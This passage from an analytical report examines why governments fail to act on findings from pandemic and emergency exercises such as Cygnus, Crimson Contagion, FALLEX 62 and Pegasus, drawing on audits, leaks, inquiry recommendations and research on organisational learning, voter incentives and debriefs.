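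In both the 1980s and the 2010s, a sizeable minority of findings were problems that no single organisation could fix. The Joint Chiefs tracked these and left the simpler ones to individual agencies. In the biological exercises, each department was responsible for its own corrective actions, but nobody was responsible for the shared ones. Officials from all four departments told GAO that no government-wide mechanism existed to make agencies carry out corrective actions, and that it was hard to hold anyone accountable for the findings. FEMA reviewed the reports that agencies submitted to its national exercise programme, but its officials said that these did not cover every exercise.

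Turnover between administrations made this worse. Two public health associations complained that lessons did not carry over. Homeland Security officials agreed that continuity suffered because each administration set its own priorities, although career staff who stayed could pass on some of the knowledge.

### Officials' claim of steady improvement

The same Homeland Security officials thought preparedness had improved steadily since the swine flu pandemic of 2009. They described an "organic process" in which the planners of one exercise try to address a problem that the previous one exposed. They had some evidence for this. Agencies rewrote the main federal plan for biological incidents in 2017, using lessons from swine flu, Ebola, Zika and exercises on anthrax attacks. Between the 2008 and 2017 versions, they also produced separate plans for Ebola, H7N9 influenza and MERS.

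These are real changes, but nearly all of them are plans, which are the easiest kind of fix to make. The 2017 plan also had the gap concerning HHS's leadership that Crimson Contagion exposed.

Officials from five of the ten states that GAO interviewed said they had felt underprepared for COVID-19, which they partly blamed on the pandemic's unprecedented complexity and size. A government can improve for ten years and still be unprepared for an emergency on that scale, so their answers do not refute the claim of steady improvement either.

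The claim may be true, but testing it would require measuring the same capability in the same way at the start and end of the decade, and nobody was collecting that data. The existing reports cannot be used instead, because in 14 of the 42 cases the documents did not identify which capabilities the exercise had tested, and the others did not follow a common standard.

### What became of the auditors' recommendations

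GAO made four recommendations to each of the four departments, 16 in all. It recommended that they jointly define the capabilities needed in a major biological emergency, decide which capabilities most needed exercising, and issue guidance on how to report on them. It also recommended that they regularly review the results of exercises and real incidents, look for root causes, and name the agencies that should address them. Three departments agreed, and the Defense Department agreed in part.

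The proposal for regular reviews had a precedent in 2009, when GAO recommended that HHS and the departments of Agriculture and the Interior periodically review what had gone wrong in outbreaks of diseases that animals pass to people. GAO later closed the recommendation as not implemented.

In the draft of the 2021 audit, the recommendations went through the Biodefense Coordination Team, a group of working-level officials. Three of the departments suggested using the Biodefense Steering Committee, whose members were department heads, and GAO agreed. This probably seemed the stronger choice, since the committee directed the team's work. In 2022 the Biden administration issued a new biodefense strategy that put the White House in charge. The committee and the team ceased to exist, and no other body took over their responsibilities.

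GAO closed all 16 recommendations as "no longer valid" because the departments no longer had the authority to carry them out, and that was still their status in January 2026. No department had refused to do the work or finished it. White House staff may have taken on some of it, and GAO said it would look into this in a separate review of the new strategy, but the four departments are no longer accountable for it. The Pentagon had handled a similar reorganisation better in the 1980s, when it gave the Readiness Command's database to a new owner.

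Agencies usually implement GAO's recommendations at a higher rate than this. Government Executive's *Agencies have only completed about half of GAO’s COVID-19 recommendations* (2024) reported that agencies had completed about half of the 428 recommendations GAO had made since the start of the pandemic four years earlier. Exercise findings have no comparable figure because nobody publishes the status of each one the way GAO does for its recommendations.

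The auditors returned to the subject after the 2022 outbreak of mpox, a disease related to smallpox. HHS led the federal response from May, and a White House team had taken over by early August. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2024) drew on interviews with officials from six states, the District of Columbia and seven local governments. The officials described trouble with communication and with getting vaccines, tests and treatments, much as others had in earlier emergencies.

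GAO found that HHS had no department-wide after-action programme. Some of its agencies ran their own, but they did not coordinate with each other and did not always consult the states or other outside organisations involved in the response. The 2021 audit had found the same gap between departments. It should be easier to close inside HHS, because all the agencies answer to one secretary.

HHS accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to create a department-wide programme and to include outsiders in it, and had written the procedures by January 2026. GAO still counts the recommendations as only partially addressed because it wants to see the procedures in use. This seems to be a stricter standard than GAO applied to the Pentagon's database in the 1980s. HHS is waiting for an exercise or a real emergency to produce a report that it can show GAO.

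## Secret, leaked and published exercise reports

Secrecy can keep a weakness from being fixed because the people who would have to act never hear of it, or because they know about it but feel little pressure to act when nobody outside knows. A government can inform every council and hospital by sending them a report privately, but that does not create outside pressure. Publishing the report can create that pressure, but councils may still never notice it.

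The date and manner of disclosure are known for Cygnus, Crimson Contagion and a 1962 NATO exercise, so researchers can check whether governments fixed any problems after disclosure that they were not already fixing.

### How the Cygnus report came out

Cygnus was never completely secret. Within weeks of the exercise, Sally Davies, then England's chief medical officer, told an international conference that the country had been unable to cope with the number of bodies. The Independent reported this in December 2016, and little seems to have followed. But outsiders could do much less with a conference remark than with a list of 22 lessons.

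Public Health England finished its report in July 2017 and addressed it to the organisations that had taken part in the exercise. *Lloyd*, an article by Peters in the local government magazine The MJ, reports that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry later heard that Whitehall had kept the lessons secret from local government. This can't be true of every council, because councils belong to local resilience forums and some forums had taken part. Most had not, although they would face the same shortage of care places in a pandemic.

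Journalists took up the subject again in March 2020. The Telegraph quoted an unnamed source who said officials had thought the results too frightening to release. Moosa Qureshi, an NHS doctor, asked for the report under the Freedom of Information Act and threatened to take the government to court. The health department resisted, arguing ministers and officials needed to develop policy in private. On 7 May The Guardian published a leaked copy. Qureshi continued his case with the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the act, and the government published the report that autumn, four years after the exercise.

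Even then, outsiders could read what had gone wrong in 2016 but not the detailed record of what officials had done about it. The table tracking the 22 lessons was marked "OFFICIAL: SENSITIVE", and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released it only in 2023. "Official" is the lowest of the three British security classifications, below "secret" and "top secret". Officials had drawn up the table in June 2020, a month after the leak. The timing suggests that publicity pushed them to account for their progress, although the pandemic alone gave them enough reason to do so.

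The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board's members knew the findings, so secrecy does not explain why the board stopped meeting. Secrecy better explains the lack of planning outside Whitehall, where councils and care homes could have prepared for a surge of hospital patients if someone had told them to expect one. The leak in May 2020 came too late for such preparation, so it is a poor test of what timely publication would have done.

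### The leaked draft of Crimson Contagion

The October 2019 draft report on Crimson Contagion was marked "For Official Use Only", a label American agencies put on unclassified papers they want to keep from general circulation. HHS had written the draft to collect comments from the organisations that had taken part in the exercise. The agencies and states that needed to act could therefore learn its contents before The New York Times obtained a copy and published it on 19 March 2020.

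The leak cannot have caused the main fixes, including the emergency money, the adapted pandemic plan and FEMA's takeover of the response, because they came before it. The way states asked for supplies was still a problem in September, after six months of publicity.

This is evidence against the idea that findings go unimplemented mainly because the public cannot see them, but it is limited because everyone involved was very busy in those six months. The leak did help outsiders judge the government. It showed that officials had described the shortages and confusion five months before the emergency, so outsiders could discount any claim that nobody had foreseen them.

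### FALLEX 62 and the Spiegel affair

In FALLEX 62, a NATO command-post exercise held in September 1962, military and civilian staffs rehearsed the opening days of a third world war. The West German news magazine Der Spiegel described the results a few weeks later in *Bedingt abwehrbereit* ("conditionally prepared for defence"), an article written mainly by its defence correspondent, Conrad Ahlers. The title came from the grade NATO had given the West German armed forces, the lowest it awarded.

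In the scenario, nuclear weapons killed 10 to 15 million people in West Germany and Britain within days. According to the magazine, medical care collapsed first, for lack of doctors, emergency hospitals and medicines. The authorities could not keep food supplies and essential transport going or direct refugees. The army was short of men and equipment, and West Germany had no emergency laws letting the government take control of supplies and transport.

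Der Spiegel was a fierce critic of the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, who wanted to rely on nuclear weapons while the Kennedy administration was pressing its allies for more conventional troops. The magazine used the findings to argue against him, so readers got the exercise results mixed with its own reporting and opinions. This is a common drawback of leaks, though an official summary would have had a different bias.

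On the night of 26 October, police investigating suspected treason occupied the magazine's offices. They arrested several journalists, and the publisher, Rudolf Augstein, spent 103 days in custody. Spanish police detained Ahlers, who was on holiday, after Strauss intervened. Strauss at first told parliament that he had played no part in this. Ministers from the smaller coalition party resigned in protest, and Strauss lost his post when Chancellor Konrad Adenauer formed a new cabinet in December. In 1965 the Federal Court of Justice refused to put Augstein and Ahlers on trial, for lack of evidence.

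The crisis was about press freedom and a minister's honesty, and people stopped arguing about the hospitals and food supplies. Still, some fixes followed. In 1965 parliament passed laws to secure food, water and transport in an emergency, and a law on building shelters, which it postponed within months to save money. FALLEX 66, held four years after the original exercise, included a partial retest. Members of parliament went into the government's bunker near Bonn and rehearsed the small emergency parliament proposed in a draft constitutional amendment. The amendment passed in 1968.

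Disclosure probably contributed little to this. The interior ministry had been working on emergency legislation since the late 1950s, so part of the remedy again predated the exercise. The amendment needed a two-thirds majority, and the affair had given its opponents a new reason to distrust a government that wanted emergency powers. Publicity may have kept civil defence on the agenda, but it may also have delayed the law.

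The responsible ministries already knew the findings of both FALLEX 62 and Crimson Contagion when the press published them. Publication could therefore only add pressure, and that pressure was mostly to establish who was to blame.

### The case for secrecy

The strongest reason to withhold a finding is that an enemy could use it. This clearly applies to the route by which a president orders a nuclear strike. It also applied to some extent in 1962, when Soviet planners would have wanted to know which West German units lacked equipment. The reason is much weaker for pandemics, because a natural outbreak has no enemy behind it. Someone planning a biological attack might exploit a published weakness, but most of what Cygnus exposed, such as the difficulty of counting care-home places, would be of little use to them.

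Where a report does contain dangerous details, officials can remove them or write a separate summary. The British government already does something similar with its National Security Risk Assessment, which is classified, by publishing a version called the National Risk Register. In its response to the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK Government (2025) describes the register as a way to inform businesses, charities and academics who have no access to the original. The same method would work for most exercises, but the department that performed badly may get to decide which details are dangerous.

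Candour is a harder problem, because people who expect to read about their mistakes in a newspaper may say less at the debriefing, and organisers may choose an easier scenario. Nifty Nugget had both a no-fault climate and classified results. But a report can describe a department's failures without naming the officials responsible. Secrecy also doesn't guarantee frankness. Public Health England had little reason to expect publication of its Cygnus report, yet many of the lessons were still vague.

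Officials also worry about public alarm. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) rejects this argument, telling the government to stop being "squeamish" about threats to the country because the public "would reward honesty and openness with trust and reassurance". The committee was writing about threats in general, and a report that names a local hospital as unprepared might worry its patients more than a general warning about cyberattacks. Still, Davies's 2016 remark about bodies did not cause any obvious panic.

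A newer argument for secrecy is that early disclosure would spoil the exercise itself. In 2026 someone asked the Scottish Government for the results of Exercise Pegasus, the British pandemic exercise of the previous autumn, which still had one phase to run. The Scottish Government's *Results from pandemic exercise Pegasus* (2026) records that officials refused, arguing that releasing draft findings while the exercise and its analysis continued would prejudice both. This is reasonable for a few months, since players who have read the evaluators' notes may change how they play and the draft conclusions may be wrong. The argument no longer applies once the exercise ends. The UK government had already published one early finding in its March 2026 strategy, apparently not expecting this to harm the last phase.

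None of these arguments justifies withholding findings from the bodies that have to act on them. The government runs a secure online service for emergency planners, ResilienceDirect, which had nearly 67,000 active users by early 2025. The service also hosts a system for sharing lessons from local and national exercises. Officials can use it to share a sensitive finding with a council without publishing it. If they have no channel that reaches the councils, publication is the crude but effective alternative.

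### The inquiry's deadlines and the government's reply

Baroness Hallett addressed both kinds of secrecy in the seventh of ten recommendations in her July 2024 report. She called for all four UK governments to publish a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise and an action plan within six. The plan should list specific steps and the body responsible for each. She also wanted them to keep reports, action plans and emergency plans in one online archive, open to everyone involved in preparing for emergencies. The full wording is in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations*.

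Under Hallett's timetable, a public list of steps and owners would have exposed the unallocated actions from Exercise Alice by August 2016.

In its January 2025 response, the UK Government agreed with the principle but narrowed nearly every part of it. The Cabinet Office's progress update that summer, *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025), left these limits in place.

| | Inquiry's recommendation | UK Government's position |
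|---|---|---|
| Exercises covered | All civil emergency exercises | "Tier 1" exercises, the largest national ones, planned at one a year |
| Grounds for withholding | National security | "Justifiable reasons", with national security as an example |
| Report | Published within three months | Published, but this may take up to 12 months |
| Action plan | Published within six months, with an owner for each step | Guidance recommends agreeing a plan within six months; no promise to publish it |
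| Online archive | One for the whole UK | Officials were still testing options in June 2025 |

Some press coverage made the offer sound more generous than it was. Markson (2025), in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, wrote that ministers would aim to publish within three months. Three months appears in the response only as best practice for circulating a report, which need not mean making it public.

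The government's concern about time is reasonable, because three months would be very short for an exercise with thousands of participants, and a rushed report could get the causes wrong. Public Health England took nine months to report on Cygnus, and HHS took five to complete its final report on Crimson Contagion. But both agencies finished in under 12 months, and HHS had a usable draft in about two months. A government could publish a short list of provisional findings at three months and the full analysis later.

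The restriction to Tier 1 exercises matters more. Cygnus, which included simulated COBR meetings, would presumably have qualified. Alice was much smaller and probably would not have, yet its findings on quarantine and testing were among the most relevant to COVID-19. The lack of a promise to publish action plans is also serious, because outsiders can learn from a report what is wrong, but not who is supposed to fix it or by when.

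### Exercise Pegasus

Pegasus is the first large test of these commitments. The Department of Health and Social Care ran it with the UK Health Security Agency, which succeeded Public Health England in this field. The department's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) lists three core days, 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025, which covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of a new disease. Live participation ended on 5 November. The exercise used an invented enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can cause meningitis or paralysis.

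Pegasus corrected one fault of Cygnus and Crimson Contagion by making players take the early decisions too. Every government department took part, and about 6,000 professionals worked on each phase, according to Westminster Brief's record of a House of Lords debate in January 2026. Players in Shetland tested the effects on a remote community, according to the Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026). In the debate, one peer objected that a real pandemic is relentless, whereas the core days were three weeks apart. The minister replied that organisers had tried to make the exercise as realistic as possible, and that it was partly meant to help people get to know each other.

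A fourth phase, on recovery, was planned for June 2026, which makes the deadlines ambiguous. If the exercise ended with live participation in November 2025, Hallett's three-month deadline was February 2026 and the government's own 12-month deadline was November 2026. If it ended with the recovery phase in June, Hallett's deadline for the report was September 2026, her deadline for the action plan is December, and the government has until mid-2027. There is a good case for evaluating all the phases together, but doing so allows a department to postpone publication by adding a phase.

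In November 2025 a member of parliament asked what the health department was doing to publish a report within three months and whether there would be an action plan. Dalton, the junior minister who replied, promised a report "in due course" and said ministers would "actively consider" implementing the findings, but did not mention an action plan (Dalton, 2025, *Infectious Diseases*). When asked which minister would be responsible for implementation, she gave the same answer, which identifies a department but no person (Dalton, 2025, *Disease Control*).

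Ministers have promised the full report for winter 2026. It does not appear to be out as of early December, but they have until the end of February to keep that promise. A report published then would come nearly 16 months after the last day of live play. There also seems to be no public confirmation that the recovery phase took place in June.

The government used some of the Pegasus results before the full report, which is an improvement on HHS's approach in 2019. In its plan for carrying out the new pandemic strategy in England, the UK Government (2026) gives one early finding, which is that decision-making roles, frameworks and guidance need to be clearer, particularly for local systems. Cygnus had produced much the same finding. The health department also tested a draft plan for respiratory pandemics during Pegasus and intends to revise it based on the first lessons.

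One of the remedies is already late. In mid-2025 the Cabinet Office said that by the end of that year it would set out, in a document, what it expects of the departments that lead on each risk. In March 2026 the strategy listed that document among actions still to be taken by 2030.

A vice-president of the Local Government Association raised a different problem in the Lords, saying that local forums were clearer about their roles thanks to Pegasus but lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained for it. The minister pointed to £460 million for health and hoped that further funding questions would be settled after a trial of new arrangements in March. Publishing the report will not provide that money, though it may help the forums argue for it.

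Since November 2025 the Cabinet Office has run a public dashboard on the inquiry's recommendations. Its *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) links to the dashboard, which officials redesigned in November 2026. The dashboard could also show what happens to Pegasus's findings, which it does not cover. Adding them, each with an owner and a date, would come close to the action plan that Hallett asked for and that ministers have not promised.

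## Explanations from research, and the studies that test them

Publishing exercise results can help only when findings lapse because outsiders don't know about them. Researchers have proposed other reasons why organisations identify a weakness but don't fix it. Some blame the way organisations learn, some blame the use of plans and reports as reassurance, and some blame what voters reward politicians for. People who run emergency services often add that the worst weaknesses are shared by several agencies.

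These explanations all sound plausible, and a reader who tries can make any of them fit a single unimplemented finding. But they make different predictions about which findings will most often go unimplemented.

| Explanation | Findings most likely to lapse | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational learning | Those that challenge a plan's basic assumptions | Simple corrections lapse just as often |
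| Symbolic planning | Those that officials can appear to address with a document | Officials keep working on a finding after the document is finished |
| Budget incentives | Those that cost money before an emergency | Cheap fixes lapse just as often |
| Ownership | Those that need several agencies | Findings for a single agency lapse just as often |

Of the explanations, a shortage of staff time had the strongest support in the Cygnus records. It should affect findings of every kind, starting with those that seem least urgent.

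### Correcting errors without questioning assumptions

Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, two of the founders of research on organisational learning, thought that learning starts when people get results they didn't expect. People can respond by changing what they do while keeping their goals and assumptions, which Argyris and Schön called single-loop learning. In double-loop learning, they question the goals and assumptions too. Argyris liked to illustrate single-loop learning with a thermostat, which turns on the heating whenever a room gets too cold. Double-loop learning starts when somebody asks whether the temperature setting is right.

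Most of the 22 official lessons from Cygnus were about making the existing approach to influenza work better. Ministers also questioned the approach itself, including the assumption that the next pandemic would behave like influenza, but officials soon dropped the ministers' ideas, as Argyris and Schön would have expected.

Their theory fits other cases less well. HHS did not have to rethink anything to adopt a supply request form that FEMA already used, nor did the British health department to write a paper on South Korea. Both tasks should therefore have been easy to complete, but they lapsed.

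Basic assumptions can also change quickly. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, American police gave up the practice of surrounding a building and waiting for a specialist team. Senior emergency managers interviewed for *Lessons We Don't Learn* (Donahue and Tuohy, 2006) said that every such team in the country had updated its procedures within 18 months. They credited frightened parents in every community, the willingness of the local police to admit a mistake, and a national police network that sent the new procedure to every department. Fire services took five years and many deaths to set up teams that stand by to rescue trapped firefighters, although many in the field already knew they were needed. The fire services' change seems to have required less rethinking than the police's, so outside pressure probably mattered more than the amount of rethinking required.

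Research on learning is more useful for explaining why a weakness comes back after an honest attempt to fix it. Donahue and Tuohy describe organisations that try out a new procedure while still using the old one. If a difficult emergency occurs before staff trust the new procedure, they go back to the old one, even if it has failed before. The organisation may have already closed the finding, and only a retest under pressure would have shown that staff would still go back to the old procedure.

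The theory is hard to disprove, because after any failure someone can point to an assumption that nobody questioned. To test it fairly, researchers would have to classify findings as shallow or deep before they knew which ones had lapsed.

### Plans and reports as reassurance

In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke calls plans that could never have worked "fantasy documents" and argues that they serve organisations and the public as symbols of control. One of his examples is companies' plans for cleaning up oil spills in Prince William Sound, Alaska, before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground there in 1989. He found the accepted strategies unrealistic.

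Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, extends the idea to the reports that officials write after disasters. He argues that officials produce these reports to prove that somebody in authority has "done something", and that the reports often don't address the real causes and solutions. It is hard to test whether anyone learned from a disaster, so officials can claim they did with little risk of contradiction. But in a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network (2013), Birkland wrote that real learning can happen even in the rush after a disaster if the people who set up an investigation guard against predictable pitfalls.

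The argument may not carry over to exercises. A disaster creates public demand for a response, whereas most exercises attract little notice. The British and American governments also withheld the reports on Cygnus and Crimson Contagion, and a document that people can't read does little to reassure them. It can still reassure ministers, as the existence of the pandemic flu board reassured Matt Hancock. Symbolic planning is therefore a more plausible explanation for exercises if the people being reassured are inside government.

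Weak recommendations are the most common evidence for this view, and health care has better figures on them than emergency planning does. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking* examined 300 investigations of incidents that harmed or could have harmed patients. It rated their 1,006 recommendations, some more than once, using criteria adapted from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Of the ratings, 6% were strong, 51% medium and 43% weak. The most frequent medium recommendation was to review or improve a policy, and the most frequent weak one was training or education. Only a fifth of the investigations produced at least one strong recommendation.

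Symbolic planning is a claim about motives, which the text of a recommendation rarely reveals. An investigator who wanted to look busy would write recommendations like these, but so would a conscientious one who had no say over staffing or equipment, or one who had only a week to finish the report. Officials' later actions are more informative. After Cygnus, officials marked two lessons as fully addressed largely because of internal briefing papers, but they also kept drafting the pandemic bill and the strategy for community care long after the exercise, with no public audience for either.

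### What voters reward

Preparing for a disaster costs money now and may bring benefits only under a later government. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether American voters give presidents a reason to spend money on preparedness. For the roughly 3,100 US counties, they combined records of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of federal disaster spending and of damage from storms, floods, fires, earthquakes and other natural events. They counted payments to farmers for lost crops and grants to families as relief spending. Preparedness spending included flood control, firefighter training, and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes.

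Their basic model is

incumbent party's vote share = county effect + election effect + β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous vote share + error.

The county effect removes anything constant about a county, such as a long-standing loyalty to one party. The election effect removes anything that affected the whole country that year, such as the state of the economy. The model then tests whether counties gave the president's party an unusually large share of the vote after receiving an unusually large amount of money. Spending and damage cover the three years before each election. The model uses logarithms of the amounts per person so that a few very large sums do not dominate the result.

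Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but, on average, did not respond to preparedness spending. They repeated the analysis five times, leaving out a different election each time. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative in four of the five versions, but in none of the five was it far enough from zero to rule out chance.

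Federal spending matched these incentives. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of nearly 16 to 1. Yet preparedness seemed to work, as a 1% increase in spending on it over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by a little over 0.1%. From estimates like this, Healy and Malhotra calculated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 over all future years.

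Applying the $15 figure to exercise findings would be a mistake, because the programmes that Healy and Malhotra studied included a great deal of physical protection, such as flood works, while findings from a pandemic exercise mostly call for a better response. When Healy and Malhotra added a separate term for spending meant to improve disaster response, its estimated effect on damage was small and indistinguishable from zero. Such spending may still be worthwhile, because a better response mostly saves lives and speeds up help, which their measure of damage to property and crops did not capture.

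The comparison between relief and preparedness is also imperfect, because relief consisted mostly of payments to individuals and preparedness mainly of public goods. Voters may simply prefer a cheque to a flood barrier, or they may never have heard about the barrier. Healy and Malhotra raise both possibilities, and point out that voters can't see how bad a disaster would have been without the preparations.

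*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the common conclusion that voters don't want prevention. It reports surveys of 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would put relief first. Majorities favoured prevention even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government. Support for putting prevention first was still high among people who had read arguments for both, averaging 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.80 among people who had read only arguments for prevention.

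People may say in a survey that they want prevention but vote based on other issues. Gilens and colleagues therefore looked at state and local ballot measures on disaster prevention and found that they passed as often as other measures. Their survey respondents came from a commercial panel rather than a random sample, but a gap of 49 percentage points is too large for the sampling alone to explain.

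The two studies are compatible if voters like prevention but rarely find out who paid for it. Relief arrives after a disaster, when reporters are already there. A president still has an incentive to neglect preparedness, because work that nobody knows about wins no votes, even if most voters would approve of it. Publicity could change that incentive if Gilens and colleagues are right, but it would do little if voters were simply indifferent. Politicians may also misjudge what the public wants. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research from 2022 in which state legislators typically believed that the public cared more about relief than preparedness.

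American pandemic funding fits the budget explanation well, since Congress spent generously only after COVID-19 arrived. But officials needed almost no money to tell states which conference calls to join, and no voter would have punished them for doing so. After Cygnus, the procedural lessons were implemented no better than the expensive ones. Voters' preferences can explain why governments fail to build laboratories, but they explain very little about why governments fail to write forms.

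### Weaknesses that several agencies share

Donahue and Tuohy concluded that most of the big lessons from disasters involve several agencies. One responder told them that when people at a disaster ask who is in charge, the usual response is "Of what?" Each agency has a legitimate job and sets up its own command post to do it. A fire chief who had worked in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 said it was hard to walk two blocks without finding another command post, and that nobody was coordinating them.

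A shared weakness can go unfixed even when every agency would benefit from fixing it. In a hypothetical case, four agencies need a common format for their situation reports. Developing it would take one agency 20 days of staff time and would save each of the four 10 days in the next emergency. Together they would save 40 days, but an agency that did the work alone would spend 20 days to save itself 10, so each has a reason to wait for another to do it. Economists know this problem well from other public goods. A common superior could order one agency to do the work, but in national emergencies the agencies' only common superior may be a president or prime minister, who is unlikely to deal with report formats.

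Agencies also have reasons to resist a shared solution. The managers who spoke to Donahue and Tuohy said agencies competed for money every day and did not trust each other enough to cooperate in a crisis. Agencies sometimes watered down joint plans because a clear plan would have settled who had authority and who got resources. The managers also said agencies would not agree to use one radio system in the same way. Reliable equipment existed, one of them said, since "CNN never goes down".

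Wildfire services are an exception. Donahue and Tuohy report that these services share a very effective nationwide system for ordering and dispatching crews and equipment. Other emergency services had not copied it and lacked the common equipment terms it requires. This suggests that agencies can solve a shared problem once they have a common arrangement for dealing with it.

Britain tried to create such an arrangement for its police, fire and ambulance services. In a 2013 report, Pollock evaluated 32 major incidents from the 1980s to the 2000s and found that the services had repeatedly failed to work together. According to *The psychology of interoperability*, a review of later research, he warned that new procedures would not be enough without changes in the services' culture, attitudes and beliefs. The Joint Emergency Services Interoperability Programme, which the services and ministers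 had set up, issued a common doctrine in 2013.

In January 2015 the programme's ministerial board commissioned a review of whether the doctrine had become established practice. The police inspectorate, HMIC, led the review. Its announcement of the results, *Review published on how the police, fire and ambulance services work together*, describes isolated good examples and a "highly inconsistent national picture". Joint working was not yet routine. By then the shared weakness had a body responsible for it, a written remedy and an outside check, which is more than most exercise findings get. Even so, two years of work had produced a doctrine but not consistent practice, as Pollock had warned.

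In the Cygnus table, officials had fully addressed shared lessons about as often as procedural ones. This gives the ownership explanation little support, but the table covers too few lessons to rule it out. The audits of American exercises show that shared findings are common, but not whether agencies fix them less often than other findings.

### Studies of many after-action reports

Several researchers have looked for patterns across many reports. Nearly all chose reports on real emergencies, and some deliberately excluded exercises. Their results are therefore indirect evidence about exercise findings, which usually get less attention and money than findings from a disaster.

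Donahue and Tuohy reviewed 21 documents on large incidents such as Hurricane Andrew in 1992, the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995 and the attacks of 11 September 2001. They considered only the lessons that each document highlighted, and did not use formal written rules for sorting passages into categories. They then spent a day with 11 experienced incident managers and asked which problems they saw at every incident. The managers named mostly the same problems that appeared in the documents: command, communications, planning, resources and public relations.

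The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the categories are so broad. Donahue and Tuohy sorted the lessons under nine headings, including "planning" and "operations", and it would be difficult to write a long report on a disaster without mentioning planning. Any two reports that each touch on seven of the nine headings must share at least five, whatever problems they describe.

The managers' accounts of why problems return are more valuable. They said politicians lost interest before the reports came out, and fear of punishment led agencies to remove the details that would have made a lesson useful. Writing the report could also do harm, they said, because it "gives us the sense that we learned lessons" even when nobody had changed the training. An Oklahoma City chief recalled that after the bombing his department thought it was ready for its next major incident, but then had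 the same problems again.

The managers were particularly critical of exercises. Evaluators often had an undisclosed correct answer in mind and criticised players for missing it, so people stayed away for fear of embarrassment. Many responders missed an exercise because it fell on another shift, and those who took part rarely got to try the same task again. The managers said they were "already exercised to death" and wanted fewer exercises with narrower goals.

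Donahue and Tuohy blame the failure to learn mainly on a lack of will and commitment rather than ability, but a few paragraphs later they write that problems recur because they are inherently very difficult to solve. These explanations differ, and the accounts of 11 managers, all from the response side, could not settle which was right. Budget officials might have given a different account.

Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger (2012), a Harvard team, used a larger sample and stricter methods in *Use of After Action Reports (AARs) to Promote Organizational and Systems Learning*. They analyzed 91 reports from a national database run by the Department of Homeland Security, 55 on the 2009–10 swine flu pandemic and 36 on Hurricanes Katrina, Gustav and Ike. Two reviewers independently picked out statements about problems in three areas, sorted them into themes, and settled disagreements by discussion.

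The 179 statements about coordinating emergency operations most often concerned confusion over roles (23%), poor knowledge of the standard American command system (17%) and trouble with situation reports (14%). Of the 81 statements about information sharing, 31% concerned outside partners such as doctors and schools. Confusion over roles made up 26% of the coordination statements for swine flu and 18% for the hurricanes, a difference that could be due to chance. The similarity supports the idea that some weaknesses belong to the response system and appear in any kind of emergency.

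Savoia and colleagues found the same weaknesses in reports from many different health departments and other organisations. This shows that the weaknesses are widespread, but not that any organisation had failed to fix them. A department confused about roles in 2009, for example, may never have faced the problem before. To show that a weakness persists, researchers need at least two reports on the same organisation, with enough time between them for a fix.

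They also found that many recommendations were too general to act on. One agency, for example, recommended a "robust" communication plan but did not say what it should contain. Many reports gave no examples of what had gone wrong and did not analyze root causes. An official who received such a report would have had to investigate the problem again before fixing it. This is a simpler explanation for some lapsed findings than any of the theories, and better evaluators could reduce the problem.

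Knox's *Analyzing after-action reports from Hurricanes Andrew and Katrina* (2013) compared a Florida report on Andrew with three federal reports on Katrina, which struck 13 years later. Many recommendations were the same or only modified, and Knox concluded that governments had not learned or institutionalised the earlier lessons. But the first report was by a committee appointed by Florida's governor, while Katrina did its worst damage in Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama. Florida could have fixed everything on its list and the federal reviewers would still have found the same faults elsewhere. The comparison is good evidence that lessons do not pass easily from one government to another, a problem the managers in the earlier study also described.

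The best comparison of this kind comes from a single state. For *An Analysis of After Action Reports From Texas Hurricanes* (2021), researchers collected 16 reports on the hurricanes of 2005 and on Hurricane Harvey in 2017. Two reviewers coded 500 pairs of problems and proposed solutions, and a third settled disagreements. Five problems appeared in both years:

- managing volunteers and checking their credentials
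- managing donations
- sharing information
- identifying which people needed a medical shelter
- finding enough transport for evacuations

Twelve years is long enough to train staff, buy equipment or sign contracts with bus companies. Some of these categories are also narrow enough that their recurrence is some evidence that the problems weren't fixed. But Texas may have doubled its evacuation transport after 2005 and still run short in a different storm in 2017. Response agencies had often written the after-action reports themselves, and the researchers concluded that the reports' inconsistent formats and lack of objective data make them a poor tool for measuring improvement.

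### Why debriefs work for teams

Research on debriefs appears to contradict this pessimism. In a debrief, people discuss what they have just done, much as they do in the "hotwash" at the end of an exercise. Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, found that debriefs improve performance. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples, totaling 2,136 participants, and found an average effect size of 0.67. Keiser and Arthur (2021) combined 61 studies and found an average effect size of 0.79.

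An effect size of this kind is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary within a group. If teams without a debrief averaged 50 in a simulator, with a standard deviation of 10, an effect size of 0.67 would mean that teams with a debrief averaged about 57. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average team with a debrief would beat about three-quarters of the teams without one. With an effect size of 0.79, it would beat nearly four-fifths, which is a large benefit from an inexpensive practice.

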